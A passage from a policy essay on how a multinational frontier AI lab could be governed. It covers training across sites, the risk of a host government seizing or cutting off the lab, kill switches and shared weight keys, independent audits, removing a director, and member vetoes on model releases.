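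Training is easier in one place. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Suppose a lab splits its chips equally between two countries, and a training run would take three months if all the chips were in one place. Training across both sites would take 5.1 to 6.9 months, while using only one site would take six, so linking the sites would gain little or nothing. The experiment dates from 2022, and newer methods may lose less time.

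The lab could instead train one model in each country and stagger the runs. Each run would have only half the chips, but if a host stopped one, the other could continue. Negotiators could also give each of two countries a site, which might prevent a dispute like the one over where to build ITER's reactor. A large host country could have several sites under one government, which would solve the energy problem but not the political one.

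The political risk has already materialized. In June 2026, a single letter from the US commerce secretary banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models for 19 days. The ban covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Nineteen days is short compared with the waits under the all-council charter, but members of a joint lab wouldn't know in advance how long a ban would last. Even a treaty that forbids such orders can't physically stop the host from entering the building.

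Hosting the lab outside the United States removes this danger but creates another. The lab would still need American chips, and Leicht thinks the US government might block their sale to a rival frontier project. He suggests threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and materials in return. European and Asian members may have enough leverage to do this, but it would put their other dealings with Washington at risk.

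Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders would protect stored models, but the host could still seize a model while it was running, when its weights would be decrypted. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, but these would work only if the host hadn't disabled them first. Forethought doesn't specify how many founders must agree to use one.

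Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, and compares this to giving each party a veto. This would bring back the wait for permission to start a run, unless the parties approved a series of runs at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technical controls Belfield and others rely on do not yet exist at the standard governance would require.

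A simpler precaution is to keep a copy of each finished model in a second member country. If the host cut off the lab, the other members could still run their latest model, though they would need machines elsewhere to train the next one. The treaty would have to authorise these transfers in advance, because an order like the one in June would forbid new transfers. Each extra copy also adds a risk of theft, so one or two well-guarded copies would be better than one for every member.

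### Speed and accountability

Governments would join a multinational lab partly to gain control over a technology that companies now control. Belfield ranks an allied project above private and national ones for legitimacy because several democratic governments would take part. If those governments leave the decisions to a director and a committee, they may seem to have paid for a lab no more accountable than a private company.

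This objection is right about some decisions but not about most of the cycle. National delegates have little to add to a cluster order or a mid-run change. Their voters have a much larger stake in how much the lab spends, which dangers it accepts and who can use its models, and the members can settle most of that before the work begins. CFG warns that many public institutions audit small expenses closely while nobody answers for the larger strategy. An all-council charter could easily have the same fault, because delegates who vote on every step share the blame for every decision.

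By setting rules in advance, members can control decisions without being present for them. CFG proposes a safety framework with stricter protections once a model passes certain levels of ability, and a separate plan for when the lab's governance should change. Forethought wants members to approve a scaling policy by a two-thirds vote. The members could then let the committee release any model below a danger threshold. But such rules may not cover an ability that first appears in a new generation of models, and someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. The members should therefore review the rules every year, and people who don't work for the director should test the models.

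Auditors can work while training continues, so they add little delay. Under CFG's plan, one independent board would audit whether the lab serves its mission, and another would audit whether it follows its safety framework. The first would publish part of its findings, and managers couldn't interfere. Auditors would need access to unreleased models, because an audit that finds a fault after release may come too late.

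Members also need to be able to dismiss the director quickly. At ITER, 13 months passed between the council's vote for reforms and the arrival of a new Director-General. A lab with a nine-month cycle could finish another model in that time. The members should be able to suspend a director at a few days' notice, with a deputy already named to take over. If dismissal takes two thirds of the votes, however, a country with 52% can protect a director whom every other member wants to remove.

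Finally, members could have the right to halt a release that the committee has approved. Suppose they have seven days to object, and objections from two of seven members stop the release for 30 days while the council holds a special meeting. At the earlier estimate of a 15% chance that this happens, the average delay is

7 + 0.15 × 30 = 11.5 days.

The delegated charter would then take about 9.9 months instead of 9.5, still two months less than if a council that met every six months had to approve every release. If one objection were enough to halt a release, the average delay would double to about 23 days. After the 30 days, the release should go ahead unless a majority votes to extend the halt. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the lab should instead withhold it until a majority approves its release.

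The lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, as Anthropic did on the day of the June order, according to Fortune (2026), but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Forethought requires the same majority for hosting a model as for publishing its weights. A faster lab could let the committee approve hosted models and require a council vote only to publish weights. Members could use the hosted model while they waited for that vote, so even a six-month wait would do them little harm.
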